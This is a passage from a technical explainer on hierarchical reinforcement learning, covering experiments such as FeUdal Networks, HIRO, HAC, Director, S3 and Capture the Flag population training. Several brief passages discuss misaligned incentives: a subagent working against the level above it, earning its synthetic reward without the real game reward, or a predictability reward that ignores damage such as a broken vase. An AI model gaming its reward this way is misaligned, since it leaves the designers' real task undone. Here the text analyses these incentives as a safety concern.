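The cosine is 1 if the movement and the subgoal point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they are opposite. Suppose the internal state had only two numbers and the subgoal was (1, 0). A movement of (3, 4) would give a cosine of 3/5, or 0.6, and so would a movement of (6, 8), because only the direction counts. The top-level agent issues a new direction at every step, and the formula averages the cosines between each of the last c = 10 directions and the movement since that direction was issued.

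Directions are more practical subgoals than destinations because the subagent can usually move some way towards an arbitrary point in the internal space, even when it can't reach it. The same direction can also be useful in many places. When Vezhnevets and colleagues replaced directions with absolute positions, performance fell.

The top-level agent learns from the task reward through this update:

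∇g(t) = A(t) ∇ cos( s(t+c) − s(t), g(t) )

A(t) is the return the agent got minus the return it had predicted. The update turns the subgoal towards the direction in which the state moved if A(t) is positive, and away from it if A(t) is negative. The top level can therefore learn even when the subagent didn't follow the subgoal, whereas the managers in the 1992 maze discarded such experience.

To justify the update, Vezhnevets and colleagues assume that the subagent's movements scatter around the chosen direction, with large deviations less likely than small ones. The synthetic reward pushes the subagent to move this way, but an untrained subagent won't do so yet. They also keep the subagent's learning signal from adjusting the subgoals, because otherwise a subgoal could become an arbitrary internal message unrelated to where the agent should go.

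They were less strict about hiding the task reward. Their subagent maximises

R + α Rᴵ

where R is the return from the game and Rᴵ the return from following directions. They drew α at random between 0 and 1 for each training run, so the subagent always received the task reward in full. In a test of simpler versions, a subagent trained on synthetic reward alone did better than the other versions but worse than the complete system. The best value of α varied. Higher values went with higher scores on two games, Gravitar and Amidar, while on others the best value could be below 1.

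On Montezuma's Revenge, the hierarchy collected the first room's 400 points within 200 million observations, then explored several more rooms and scored up to 2,600. A flat agent of about the same size, with a recurrent network for memory, needed more than 300 million observations to reach 400 and made no further progress until about 900 million. Two of the subgoals the hierarchy learned corresponded roughly to the ladder and key that Kulkarni and colleagues had chosen by hand for h-DQN. But h-DQN needed only about 4.3 million steps for the same room. The two experiments differ in other ways, but the gap suggests that a ready-made list of objects saves a lot of exploration.

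Vezhnevets and colleagues ran each method 100 times with random settings, and these scores are averages of the top five runs. They searched harder for good settings for the flat agent on this game, which makes the comparison fairer. But the two agents differed in discount factor as well as in number of levels. A reward 500 steps away keeps 61% of its value at the top-level agent's discount factor of 0.999, but less than 1% at the flat agent's 0.99.

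The advantage also depended on the game. On Frostbite, which requires long-term planning, the hierarchy scored about seven times as much as the other agents. The flat agent did better on Alien, and also on Seaquest and Breakout, where a short-sighted policy is good enough.

### Reward for changing the screen

Dilokthanakul, Pawlowski and colleagues (2017), in *Feature Control as Intrinsic Motivation for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, used a simpler subgoal that still required no knowledge of the game. They rewarded the subagent for changing a chosen part of the image, reasoning that controlling parts of the environment is useful in most tasks.

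They tried two versions. In pixel control, the top-level agent picks one of 36 square patches of the screen, or none, and keeps that choice for 100 steps. At each step the subagent's synthetic reward is

0.05 × (squared change in the patch) / (squared change in the whole image)

If the chosen patch accounts for 40% of the change, the reward is 0.02. In feature control, the top-level agent picks one of 32 feature maps, which are patterns the neural network has learned to detect in the image. The reward is again based on a share, in this case the chosen map's share of the total change across all the maps. Feature control learned more slowly than pixel control at first, probably because the network had to learn features worth controlling, but it usually scored higher after 100 million frames.

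The subagent also received part of the task reward:

reward = β × task reward + (1 − β) × synthetic reward

Dilokthanakul and colleagues tested five values of β on four games, with four runs for each. Feature control worked best with β = 0.75 on all four. With no task reward (β = 0), the subagent did very badly, since it could only follow a limited set of commands. With β = 0.25, it did worse than a flat agent on Q*bert, a game with frequent rewards. With only task reward (β = 1), the hierarchy did about as well as the flat agent.

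Because points in the game are rare, the synthetic reward could make up most of what the subagent learned from, even though its weight was only 0.25 and the game reward's was 0.75. The experiment capped each game reward at 1, so getting the key added 0.75 to the subagent's reward. The synthetic reward added at most 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.0125 per step, but over the 100 steps of a single subgoal that could add up to 1.25, ignoring discounting.

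Recordings of the pixel-control agent illustrate both effects. In one, the subagent moved the explorer to the chosen patch and made him jump around there, which earned synthetic reward but got him no closer to the key. In another, the top-level agent chose a patch on the ladder leading to the key. When it switched to a different patch, the subagent ignored the new command and collected the key, which it had an incentive to do because it also received task reward.

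After Dilokthanakul and colleagues lengthened the stretches of play used for each update, feature control reached about the same maximum score as FeUdal Networks with less than a fifth of the observations. They warned that the two results weren't directly comparable, because their version of the game added randomness differently. At first they credited part of the improvement to the hierarchy, which they thought let the agent explore through longer, more purposeful movements.

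### A flat agent with the same reward

On 22 November 2017, Dilokthanakul and colleagues added an update to the paper that reversed this conclusion. They had trained a flat agent on the same mixture of task reward and feature-control reward, and it did as well on Montezuma's Revenge as their hierarchical agent. They concluded that the top-level agent's decisions "do not significantly contribute to the success" of the system.

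The new result filled a gap in the original comparison:

| | Task reward only | Task reward plus feature-control reward |
|---|---|---|
| Flat agent | Baseline | As good as the hierarchy (added in November) |
| Hierarchy | About the same as the baseline | Much better than the baseline |

The first version of the paper had only three of these four results. They showed that the hierarchy needed the synthetic reward to beat the baseline, but not whether the synthetic reward would help without the hierarchy. The fourth result shows that the agent improves whenever it receives the synthetic reward, whether or not a top-level agent chooses subgoals.

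Dilokthanakul and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. To earn the extra reward, the network has to learn which parts of the image it can affect, and it can use that knowledge to play the game. The extra reward therefore gives it something to learn from before it has scored any points. Earlier work had found a similar benefit from training a flat agent on such side tasks. As they point out, though, an extra reward can also change which policy is best. Their formula isn't potential-based, so it isn't guaranteed to avoid this.

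The note is strong evidence against their own explanation of their results, but weaker evidence about hierarchies in general. It covers one game and one kind of subgoal, and it doesn't specify which feature changes the flat agent was rewarded for. The top-level agent also had less to contribute here than in h-DQN, because changing almost any part of an image is useful practice, whereas going to the wrong ladder wastes time. A flat agent rewarded for touching any object might just return to the nearest one. Kulkarni and colleagues didn't report such an agent, so whether the hierarchy itself helped h-DQN remains an open question. FeUdal Networks has the same gap, and later experiments on simulated ants in mazes tested the contribution of hierarchy more directly.

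The result also matters for the 2016 oversight proposal, in which synthetic rewards were meant to reduce the number of human judgements needed. If the faster learning comes from the dense reward, designers might get the same reduction by adding that reward to a single agent. This would avoid the risk of a subagent working against the level above, although the single agent could still pursue the dense reward at the expense of the task. Mixing the task reward into a subagent's reward needn't require extra judgements, because the same score can train both levels.

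Xing (2019), in *Learning and Exploiting Multiple Subgoals for Fast Exploration in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, gave the subagent three subgoals at once: a patch, a feature map and a direction to move in. The subagent earned reward for following any of them, plus a share of the task reward. The system reached the same top score on Montezuma's Revenge as earlier hierarchies, in fewer steps. Versions with one or two subgoals took longer to reach it. However, each extra subgoal also added a source of dense reward, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of better commands from the effect of more reward. Xing also found that Ape-X, a flat agent, did far better than the hierarchies on Alien and Frostbite.

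### How agents later mastered the game

These hierarchies didn't have the best scores even when they were new. DQN-CTS, a flat agent from 2016, earned a bonus for reaching screens that a statistical model found unfamiliar. A table in *Go-Explore* (2019) lists DQN-CTS at 3,705, above FeUdal Networks at 2,600. The survey *Deep Learning for Video Game Playing* (2017) describes an agent, Ape-X DQfD, that instead used recordings of expert play to get past the first level.

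The following scores are only a rough guide to progress, because researchers tested their agents under different conditions. Gorila's score, for example, is 4.16 in one source and 84 in another. An average human player scores 4,753.

| Agent | Year | Points | What guided exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| h-DQN | 2016 | About 400 | Objects chosen by a top-level agent |
| DQN-CTS | 2016 | 3,705 | Bonus for unfamiliar screens |
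| FeUdal Networks | 2017 | Up to 2,600 | Directions chosen by a top-level agent |
| Agent57 | 2020 | 9,352 | Bonus for unfamiliar screens |
| Go-Explore, from screen images | 2020 | 43,791 | Return to saved states |
| Go-Explore, with a policy | 2020 | 97,728 | Reward for retracing a saved route |
| Go-Explore, with knowledge of the game | 2020 | 1,731,645 | Return to saved states |

Agent57 (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) was the first deep reinforcement learning agent to beat the human benchmark on all 57 games in the standard Atari set. It learns 32 policies that differ in the weight they give to novelty and to distant rewards. A meta-controller picks one at the start of each game and learns from the final score. As in h-DQN, a rarely rewarded chooser selects among policies that earn frequent rewards, but Agent57's meta-controller sets no subgoals and chooses only once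 per game.

That choice improved the average result over ten difficult games, but perhaps not the result on Montezuma's Revenge, where a version with the meta-controller averaged 7,967 points and a similar version without it averaged 11,540. Scores varied so much between runs that the difference may be due to chance. The novelty bonus probably mattered more. An agent that had a meta-controller but no bonus scored 3,000, and MuZero, which plans ahead and was the strongest agent on many other games, scored 0.

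Go-Explore raised the scores much further. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga et al., 2020) argues that earlier agents lost track of promising places they had visited, and often failed to return to them because they kept exploring on the way back. For example, the explorer might reach a distant ladder once, then die on the next attempt because of a random action near the start.

Their solution has two stages:

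1. The program groups similar screens into cells and keeps a list of every cell it has reached, with the best route to each. It repeatedly picks a cell from the list, restores the simulator to that point, takes up to 100 random actions, and adds any new cells.
2. It then uses the best routes as demonstrations to train a single policy, which has to play from the start of the game without restoring saved states. This training includes random disturbances, so the policy can't succeed by replaying a fixed list of actions.

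With cells made from shrunken screen images, the trained policies averaged 43,791 points. With cells that recorded the room, the explorer's position, the level and the keys he held, they averaged 1,731,645, above the human record of 1.2 million. The time limit on each game, rather than the policy's skill, limited the score. Without it, one agent frequently scored over 40 million. Neither version used subagents. Both stages depended on routes found by restoring the simulator to earlier states, which a robot in a real building can't do.

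A third version trains a policy to travel back to saved states instead of restoring them. It is the closest of the later methods to the hierarchies above. For each attempt, the program picks a cell and gives the policy the saved route to it, one cell at a time. The policy receives a reward of 1 for reaching the next cell on the route or a cell slightly further along, and 3 for reaching the last cell. It also receives the game's reward, limited to between −2 and 2, so it learns from a mixture of synthetic and task reward, like the subagents in FeUdal Networks and feature control.

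A fixed rule, rather than a top-level agent, chooses which cells to aim for, favouring those the program has explored less. Ecoffet and colleagues found that after returning to a saved cell, the program discovered about four times as many new cells when it gave the policy further cells to aim for as when it took random actions. This is good evidence that a policy trained to reach subgoals can help with exploration, even if no second agent learns to choose them. But the cells again recorded the room, position, level and keys, so this version, like h-DQN, relied on its designers to decide which differences between screens mattered.

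## Ant mazes: testing what the hierarchy contributes

The experiments on Montezuma's Revenge left open whether a second level helps once a flat agent has the same dense reward. Researchers have tested this more directly on the "ant", a simulated four-legged robot with two motors in each leg. The ant has to learn to walk and to navigate, often in the same training run. A hierarchy seems to suit this problem, because a top-level agent can choose where to go while a subagent works out how to move the legs.

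### Three obstacle courses

In 2018, Nachum and colleagues set the ant three navigation tasks that later researchers have reused:

- In Ant Maze, the ant has to walk to the far end of a U-shaped corridor.
- In Ant Push, a movable block stands between the ant and its target. If the ant walks straight ahead, it pushes the block into the passage and shuts itself out. It has to go around to the left and push the block aside.
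- In Ant Fall, a gap separates the ant from its target. The ant has to push a block into the gap and walk across it.

An attempt lasts 500 steps and succeeds if the ant ends within 5 units of the target. At each step, the task reward is minus the distance to the target, so the top-level agent's reward is dense here.

The reward is also misleading. In the maze, the ant starts at (0, 0) and the target is at (0, 16), behind a wall. The corridor leads east to (16, 0), north to (16, 16) and then back west. The ant earns −16 per step at the start and about −22.6 at the first corner. If it heads straight for the target, it gets stuck at the wall about 12 units away, where it earns −12 per step. To reach the target, it must first pass through areas with lower rewards. These tasks therefore test whether a hierarchy can overcome a misleading dense reward, but not whether its top level can learn from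 a sparse one.

### Old records of a subagent that has since improved

The ant needs millions of steps of practice, so it helps to store past experience and learn from it repeatedly. Non-stationarity makes this difficult in a hierarchy.

Suppose that early in training, the top-level agent gave the subagent the subgoal of moving the ant 8 units east. The subagent could barely keep the ant upright, and the ant moved 1 unit. The system stored a record of the starting state, the subgoal, the reward and the place where the ant ended up. The subagent has since learned to walk, and the same subgoal would now move the ant 8 units. A top-level agent that trains on the old record will learn that this subgoal gets the ant almost nowhere.

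A flat agent doesn't have this problem, because the same motor forces in the same state have the same effect throughout training. Designers of a hierarchy could throw away old records, which wastes experience, or freeze the subagent, as some later language-model systems do. Two other methods keep the records and correct them.

### HIRO: finding the subgoal that fits today's subagent

Nachum and colleagues called their system HIRO, for hierarchical reinforcement learning with off-policy correction ("off-policy" means that the agent learns from experience gathered by an older policy). Its subgoals are desired changes in the position of the ant's body and limbs, and its subagent earns the distance reward described earlier. Between the top level's decisions, the system updates the subgoal so that the target stays in the same place:

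gₜ₊₁ = sₜ + gₜ − sₜ₊₁

For example, if the subgoal is 8 units east and the ant moves 1 unit east, the reward is −7 and the next subgoal is 7 units east.

To correct an old record, HIRO looks for a subgoal that would make today's subagent do what the old one did:

1. The system takes a record from memory, including the states the ant passed through and the actions it took.
2. It lists ten candidate subgoals: the original one, the change of position that actually happened, and eight random variations on that change.
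3. For each candidate g̃, it calculates what today's subagent would do in the recorded states and adds up the squared differences from the recorded actions: D(g̃) = Σ ‖ aᵢ − μ(sᵢ, g̃ᵢ) ‖². Here aᵢ is a recorded action and μ is the subagent's present policy.
4. It relabels the record with the candidate that has the smallest total, and the top-level agent learns from the result.

Suppose the ant had only one motor and the record covered two steps, with actions of 0.1 and 0.3. Given "8 east", the current subagent would choose 0.9 and 0.8, so D = 0.8² + 0.5² = 0.89. Given "1 east", it would choose 0.2 and 0.2, so D = 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. The system therefore changes the label to "1 east". The record now accurately describes what happens when the top-level agent gives the current subagent that instruction.

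The following are the success rates of the best policies found within 10 million steps, averaged over ten runs:

| Task | HIRO | FeUdal-style hierarchy | SNN4HRL | VIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Maze | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Ant Push | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Ant Fall | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

SNN4HRL first trains a subagent to move in varied ways, then freezes it and trains the top level. VIME is a flat agent with an exploration bonus, which makes it a stronger baseline than a plain flat agent. The plain flat agent also made almost no progress. The FeUdal-style hierarchy copied three features of FeUdal Networks because the original code was not available, so its score may not reflect how well the original would perform.

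Nachum and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of HIRO. It often did quite well without relabelling, but relabelling helped considerably on Ant Push and Ant Fall. Training the subagent for 2 million steps and then freezing it made results worse on the harder navigation tasks, probably because the ant needs different movements at different stages. On a simpler task, collecting apples while avoiding bombs, the version with the frozen subagent did better than standard HIRO, so HIRO's correction does not remove all the problems of training both levels at once.

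The choice of subgoals mattered more than relabelling. When the top level set subgoals in a learned representation, as in FeUdal Networks, the system learned almost nothing. When subgoals are raw positions, the subagent's reward is meaningful from the start of training.

### Hindsight: treating the place reached as the place intended

Levy, Platt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight*, chose a different correction. Their method, hierarchical actor-critic (HAC), trains each level as if the level below it were already perfect. Its subgoals are also states, and a subagent has at most H actions in which to reach one. Every level earns the same simple reward:

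r = 0 if the agent has reached its goal, and −1 otherwise

The subagent's reward is therefore much less informative than HIRO's, because an ant that almost reaches a subgoal gets the same reward as one that falls over. To compensate, the system adds three kinds of record to its memory.

The first changes the recorded subgoal to match what the ant did. If the top-level agent asked for "8 east" and the ant moved 1 unit east, the system records the subgoal as "1 east". A competent subagent would always get the ant there, so the record stays correct as the subagent learns. HIRO might also choose "1 east", but it would do so because that subgoal fits the present subagent's actions.

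The second changes the goal. The system copies a series of records and, in the copies, replaces the goal with a state that the agent reached. A failed attempt then counts as a success at reaching that state, so every attempt gives each level at least one record with a reward of 0.

These two kinds of record only cover subgoals that the agent can reach within H actions, so they never correct the estimates for more distant subgoals. If some of those estimates happen to be too high, the top-level agent may keep choosing subgoals that the subagent can't reach. The third kind of record prevents this. Some of the time, the system tests a subgoal by having the subagent follow its policy without random exploration. If the subagent misses the subgoal, the top-level agent receives a penalty of −H.

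With H = 5, a route of three subgoals that ends at the goal is worth −1 − 1 + 0 = −2, ignoring discounting. A subgoal the subagent can't reach is worth −5, so the top-level agent learns to prefer the route. Tests are much rarer than the other records, so the penalty has less influence on subgoals the subagent can't reach yet but could learn to.

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Hindsight* (Levy, Platt and Saenko, 2018) illustrates the benefit of a hierarchy with a row of five squares. The agent starts on square 1 and must reach square 5, and each subgoal lasts for at most two moves. Suppose the agent happens to move right every time. In the first episode, the top level learns that square 3 leads to square 5. In the second, it learns that square 1 leads to square 3, and by then the subagent has learned the moves in between. A flat Q-learner passes value back by only one square per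 episode, so it needs four episodes. In an experiment with nine squares, a hierarchy with two levels of subgoals succeeded almost every time after 3 episodes, while the flat learner took 8.

The 2017 paper tested HAC on grids, a pendulum, a robot arm and the ant, both in the open and in a four-room building. In every task, three-level agents did better than two-level agents, which did better than flat, one-level agents. The flat agents also used hindsight, so hindsight alone doesn't explain the difference.

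HAC also beat HIRO on the pendulum, the arm and the ant in the open, the three tasks where Levy and colleagues compared them. But HIRO did not learn from changed goals, so the comparison doesn't show which method corrects old subgoals better. *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) compares the two corrections within one system on the U-shaped maze. Both made learning faster, but HIRO's worked better than HAC's.

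Changing the goal in hindsight also limits which tasks HAC can learn, because a program must be able to score any attempt against any goal. That is easy when the goal is a position. But if the task is to clean an office and a person gives the result a low score, the system can't count the attempt as a success at a different goal unless somebody can say which goal it achieved.

Even with hindsight, the top level has to discover useful subgoals. To help it do so, *Curious Hierarchical Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (Röder, Eppe and colleagues, 2020) gave every level of HAC a bonus for reaching states that that level had predicted badly. In the four-room building, the bonus raised the ant's success rate from 0.4–0.5 to 0.65–0.8. In the open, where the ant has less to explore, the rate was about 0.9 with or without the bonus.

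### Flat agents that explore like a hierarchy

HIRO solved tasks on which flat agents made almost no progress, but this did not explain why the hierarchy helped. A flat policy that decides at every step can in principle do anything a hierarchy can. *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* (Nachum, Tang and colleagues, 2019) tested four possible explanations.

Two of the four possible benefits of hierarchy concern time. The top-level agent makes fewer decisions per attempt, so reward information passes back through fewer decisions, and a random choice that lasts ten steps moves the ant further than ten separate random choices. The other two concern what the agent chooses between. A choice between places may be easier to learn from than a choice between motor forces, and trying random places may be a better way to explore than trying random forces.

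The experiments used Ant Maze, Ant Push and two tasks in which the ant has to push a small block to a target. The first experiment used a modified HIRO in which two lengths could be varied separately: how many steps a decision lasted while the ant gathered experience, and how many steps each training record covered. HIRO normally uses ten for both. Records longer than one step were crucial in Ant Maze and Ant Push, but lengthening them further gave no consistent benefit. Longer decisions during exploration tended to help on every task except Ant Maze. Even with one-step decisions, the hierarchy often did much better than a flat agent, so the length of decisions could not fully explain its advantage.

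The second experiment separated the hierarchy's effect on learning from its effect on exploration. A flat "shadow" agent trained alongside the hierarchy, with 30% of its training data coming from the hierarchy's experience and 70% from its own. If the hierarchy's main advantage was that its choices were easier to learn from, the shadow agent should have failed, because it still had to choose motor forces.

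The shadow agent did about as well as the hierarchy on three tasks and slightly worse on Ant Maze. To do so, it needed multi-step rewards, a standard technique for flat agents. Instead of correcting its estimate after a single reward, the agent adds up several rewards first:

target = rₜ₊₁ + rₜ₊₂ + rₜ₊₃ + γ Q(sₜ₊₃, a′)

Three steps worked best. A flat agent with multi-step rewards but without the hierarchy's experience made no real progress, so the experience was essential.

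The third experiment asked whether flat agents could gather equally good experience themselves. Nachum and colleagues designed two ways of doing this:

- **Explore & Exploit** uses two agents that both control the motors directly. One earns the task reward. The other earns synthetic reward for reaching places that the system picks at random. Every few steps, the system chooses which agent will act, picking the explorer 20% of the time. Both agents learn from all the experience.
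- **Switching Ensemble** uses five agents that all earn the task reward. Every few steps, the system picks one of them at random to act.

Explore & Exploit matched the hierarchy on every task except the harder block-pushing one, and Switching Ensemble matched it on all except Ant Push. Neither method has a top-level agent that learns to choose subgoals. Both usually did better when an agent stayed in control for several steps.

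| Possible benefit of hierarchy | Finding |
|---|---|
| Learning from decisions that last several steps | Helps, but multi-step rewards give a flat agent the same benefit |
| Exploring with decisions that last several steps | Helps, with or without a hierarchy |
| Learning from choices between places instead of motor forces | No noticeable benefit |
| Exploring by trying to reach places | Helps, with or without a hierarchy |

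This is much better evidence than the late update to the feature-control paper, because it covers several tasks and tests each explanation separately. For these tasks, it is convincing evidence that the hierarchy mainly helped the ant explore. It is weaker evidence against synthetic reward, since the explorer in Explore & Exploit is much like a subagent. The system could do without a top-level agent that learned which goals to set.

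That also suggests a way to reduce the safety risk. In a hierarchy, the subagent trained on synthetic reward carries out every action, even after training. With Explore & Exploit, the designers could use the explorer only to gather experience and then deploy the agent that learned from the task reward. The explorer might still do damage during training. The deployed agent could still exploit flaws in the task reward, but it would have no separate objective.

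Nachum and colleagues limit their conclusions to the designs and tasks they tried. They did not test whether a trained subagent helps with a new task, although such reuse was a main reason for the feudal and MAXQ designs. They also gave the hierarchies the ant's coordinates as ready-made subgoals. They note that tasks with sparser rewards may need other ways to explore. Some separation between agents was still useful, since performance fell sharply when they merged the two policies of HIRO or Explore & Exploit into a single network with separate outputs.

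### Director: subgoals from a camera

In *Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels*, Hafner, Lee and colleagues (2022) removed two of these advantages. Their ant receives camera images and readings from its own joints, but not its coordinates. The task reward is sparse because the ant earns it only while touching the target.

Their system, Director, trains a neural network, called a world model, to compress the ant's observations into 1,024 numbers and predict how those numbers will change. Both levels learn from attempts simulated by this model, in which they act with their current policies. This is another solution to non-stationarity, because the top-level agent never has to learn from the behaviour of an earlier version of the subagent.

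A subgoal is a state of the world model, which consists of 1,024 numbers. Choosing them all at once would be too hard for the top-level agent, so a second network learns to compress each state into a code of eight symbols. Each symbol has eight possible values, which gives 8⁸, or about 16.8 million, possible codes. Every eight steps, the top-level agent picks a code, and the network turns it back into a full state for the subagent to reach.

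The subagent's reward measures how similar the new state s is to the subgoal g:

r = (g · s) / m², where m is the larger of ‖g‖ and ‖s‖

Suppose each state had only two numbers and the subgoal was (3, 4), which has length 5. If the subagent reached (3, 4), it would earn 25/25 = 1. If it reached (6, 8), which points the same way but is twice as long, it would earn 50/100 = 0.5. Cosine similarity would be 1 in both cases, but this formula gives the full reward only when the length matches as well as the direction.

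The top-level agent earns the task reward plus a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. The bonus is the error the second network makes when it compresses and reconstructs a state, which is large for states the network has rarely seen. The system scales the two returns to a similar size, then gives the bonus a tenth of the weight. Without a bonus, the top-level agent might keep choosing familiar subgoals the subagent already knows how to reach.

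Hafner and colleagues tested Director on four mazes of increasing size, with five runs each. They compared it with DreamerV2 and Plan2Explore, two flat agents that also learn world models. DreamerV2 learned only the smallest maze. Plan2Explore, which has an exploration bonus, made some progress in that maze, but its movements were so erratic that the ant often flipped over. Neither succeeded in the larger mazes, while Director learned to reach the target in all four.

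A similar pattern appeared in a simpler game that required no walking skill. The agent had to step on coloured pads in the right order and earned nothing until it had stepped on all of them. Plan2Explore scored some points with four pads, struggled with five and failed with six, but Director learned all the versions.

These results support using hierarchy when task rewards are sparse and the subagent never receives them. They don't overturn the 2019 finding, because exploration may also account for Director's success. Plan2Explore has an exploration bonus, but unlike the explorer in Explore & Exploit, it doesn't spend several steps at a time trying to reach a chosen state. Hafner and colleagues leave a full explanation of why Director succeeds to future work.

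They also tried giving the subagent some task reward, at half the weight of its reward for reaching subgoals. On standard benchmarks such as Atari games and simulated walking, Director learned many tasks without this task reward, and adding it closed the remaining performance gap to DreamerV2. The feature-control subagent had done very badly without task reward. Director's subagent may have managed without it because its subgoals describe whole situations instead of changes to part of an image. Task reward still helped when the top-level agent's subgoals left out details that mattered.

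The world model can turn a subgoal back into an image, so people can see which subgoal the top-level agent has chosen. In one maze, the images showed a purple wall halfway along the route, then the target. In the survival game Crafter, they showed an inventory with more wood. Hafner and colleagues suggest that this could help people investigate failures and perhaps step in before one happens. But the images don't show what the subagent will do to reach the subgoal.

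In another game, the top-level agent set subagents the goal of producing the flash that appears when the player collects a reward and moves to a new place. Collecting the reward was the only way to produce the flash. If a subagent could produce it another way, it would earn its synthetic reward without collecting the game's reward.

### S3: a dense reward for predictable subgoals

Director's exploration bonus gives its top-level agent a second source of reward. *S3* (Srivastava and Jerath, July 2026), short for "stable subgoal selection", also adds a dense reward at the top, but for nearly the opposite purpose. It encourages the top-level agent to choose subgoals that the subagent carries out reliably.

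A neural network learns to predict where the ant will be at the end of a subgoal. It predicts a range of possible places, because a small difference in how the ant pushes a block can lead to a very different result. The system measures how spread out these places are and gives each choice of subgoal a potential:

Φ(s, g) = −β × (sum of the variances of the predicted final state)

β sets how much predictability counts. The top-level agent's extra reward is the change in potential from one subgoal to the next. With β = 0.1, moving from a subgoal with a total variance of 9 to one with a variance of 1 adds −0.1 − (−0.9) = 0.8 to its reward. Moving the other way subtracts 0.8.

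Srivastava and Jerath use changes in potential so that the terms cancel and the best policy stays the same, as in the shaping theorem of Ng and colleagues. Their potential depends on the chosen subgoal as well as the state, so they rely on a later extension of that theorem. Their published procedure leaves out the discount factor, so the terms do not cancel exactly in a discounted return, and a small preference for predictable subgoals may remain.

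They added this reward to HRAC, a hierarchy that limits the top-level agent to subgoals within a set number of steps. These are the success rates after 5 million steps, averaged over five runs, with standard errors:

| Task | S3 | HRAC | HIRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Fall | 0.374 ± 0.054 | 0.000 ± 0.000 | 0.059 ± 0.059 |
| Ant Push | 0.186 ± 0.107 | 0.180 ± 0.180 | 0.134 ± 0.101 |
| Ant Maze | 0.827 ± 0.024 | 0.832 ± 0.039 | 0.790 ± 0.067 |

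Only the gain on Ant Fall is clear. Srivastava and Jerath also claim an improvement on Ant Push, but the difference is much smaller than the errors. They expected little benefit on Ant Maze because walking along a corridor is already predictable. In Ant Fall, the ant can't recover from a badly placed block, so it makes sense that reliability matters more there.

Even on Ant Fall, S3 may not do better than HIRO at its best. In 2018, HIRO scored 0.66 on that task and 0.92 on Ant Push, far more than in this comparison. Those scores came from the best policies found in twice as many steps, though, and the task reward may have been different. The comparison with HRAC is more informative because S3 is HRAC with the extra reward. It suggests that the reward can help a hierarchy that would otherwise fail.

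In Ant Push, pushing the block from the south permanently closes the route to the target. Early in training, the predicted final positions overlapped the area where this happens, but by the end they stayed clear of it. Here the predictable subgoals were also the safer ones, but the reward only measures predictability. If a cleaning robot always broke a vase when given a certain subgoal, the outcome would be perfectly predictable, and this reward would give the top-level agent no reason to avoid that subgoal.

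## Capture the Flag: dense rewards selected by winning

In the ant mazes and Atari games, people wrote the formulas for the dense rewards. For The Win, a system that plays a team video game, starts with rough dense rewards, and a selection process adjusts them by favouring the agents that win. This process takes the place of the top-level agent, but it works between matches, across a population of 30 agents, and never sets a subgoal during play.

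### Thirteen events worth rewarding

Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, trained agents to play Capture the Flag in a modified version of Quake III Arena. Two teams of two try to take the flag from the other team's base and carry it back to their own. A player tagged by an opponent drops any flag they are carrying and is sent back to base. The team with more captures after five minutes wins. Each agent receives only the screen image from its own point of view and the points it scores. The map changes from match to match.

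The task reward is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. A match lasts 4,500 steps and the agents' discount factor is 0.99, so a win is worth only about 2 × 10⁻²⁰ at the start. An agent trained on this reward alone learned nothing, even though it also practised pixel control as a side task.

The game also registers 13 kinds of event, such as picking up a flag. Quake has its own points for some of them, which can serve as a hand-written dense reward. For The Win instead gives each agent its own weight for every event. The weights start at random sizes, but the designers chose which would be positive and which negative. These are some of the events:

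| Event | Quake's points | Sign of the agent's weight |
|---|---|---|
| The agent captures the flag | 6 | + |
| A teammate captures the flag | 5 | + |
| The agent tags an opponent carrying the flag | 2 | + |
| The agent picks up the flag | 1 | + |
| A teammate picks up the flag | 0 | + |
| An opponent tags the agent | 0 | − |
| The opponents capture the flag | 0 | − |

### Learning within matches and selection between them

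The system has two objectives. Within matches, each agent learns a policy π that maximises its own weighted events:

J_inner(π | w) = E[ Σ γᵗ w(ρₜ) ]

Here ρₜ is the event at step t, w(ρₜ) is the agent's weight for it, and the average is over maps, teammates and opponents. Suppose an agent has a weight of 2 for picking up the flag and 6 for capturing it. If it picks up the flag now and captures it ten seconds (150 steps) later, its discounted reward for the two events is 2 + 0.99¹⁵⁰ × 6, or about 3.3, whether or not its team wins.

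Between matches, selection favours weights and settings that lead to wins:

J_outer(w, φ) = P( the agent's team wins, after the agent has trained with w and φ )

φ stands for the settings of the learning algorithm, such as the learning rate. This objective has no discount factor, so a win counts in full although it comes at the end of the match.

For The Win uses population based training as its selection method. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) introduced this method for tuning settings during training.

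1. The system picks an agent and three others of similar skill, and splits them into two teams at random. Each agent learns from its own weights.
2. The results update each agent's Elo rating, an estimate of skill borrowed from chess.
3. From time to time, the system compares two agents. It uses their ratings to estimate how often a team made up of one would beat a team made up of the other. Depending on whether this estimate passes a threshold of 70%, the losing agent copies the better one's policy, weights and settings.
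4. Most copied values stay the same, but each has a 5% chance of moving up or down by 20%. The agent then plays 1,000 games before its values can change again.

The 2017 paper has a small example of why it can help to change the reward during training. The true score is

Q = 1.2 − (θ₀² + θ₁²)

but the learner can only follow the slope of a substitute,

Q̂ = 1.2 − (h₀θ₀² + h₁θ₁²)

Both θs start at 0.9. With h = (1, 0), training shrinks θ₀ to zero but leaves θ₁ at 0.9, so the true score stops at 1.2 − 0.81 = 0.39. With h = (0, 1), training shrinks θ₁ instead, and the score stops at the same value. But if a learner starts with the first setting and later switches to the second, both θs shrink and the score approaches 1.2. Selection can find this switch because it only requires measuring the true score, not knowing its formula.

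### The optimal reward problem

It may seem strange that an agent could win more often by maximising something other than winning. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, studied this as a problem of its own. They separate the reward that an agent learns from, r, from a fitness function F, which measures what the designer wants. The optimal reward is the one that leads to the highest average fitness:

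r* = arg max E[ F(h) ]

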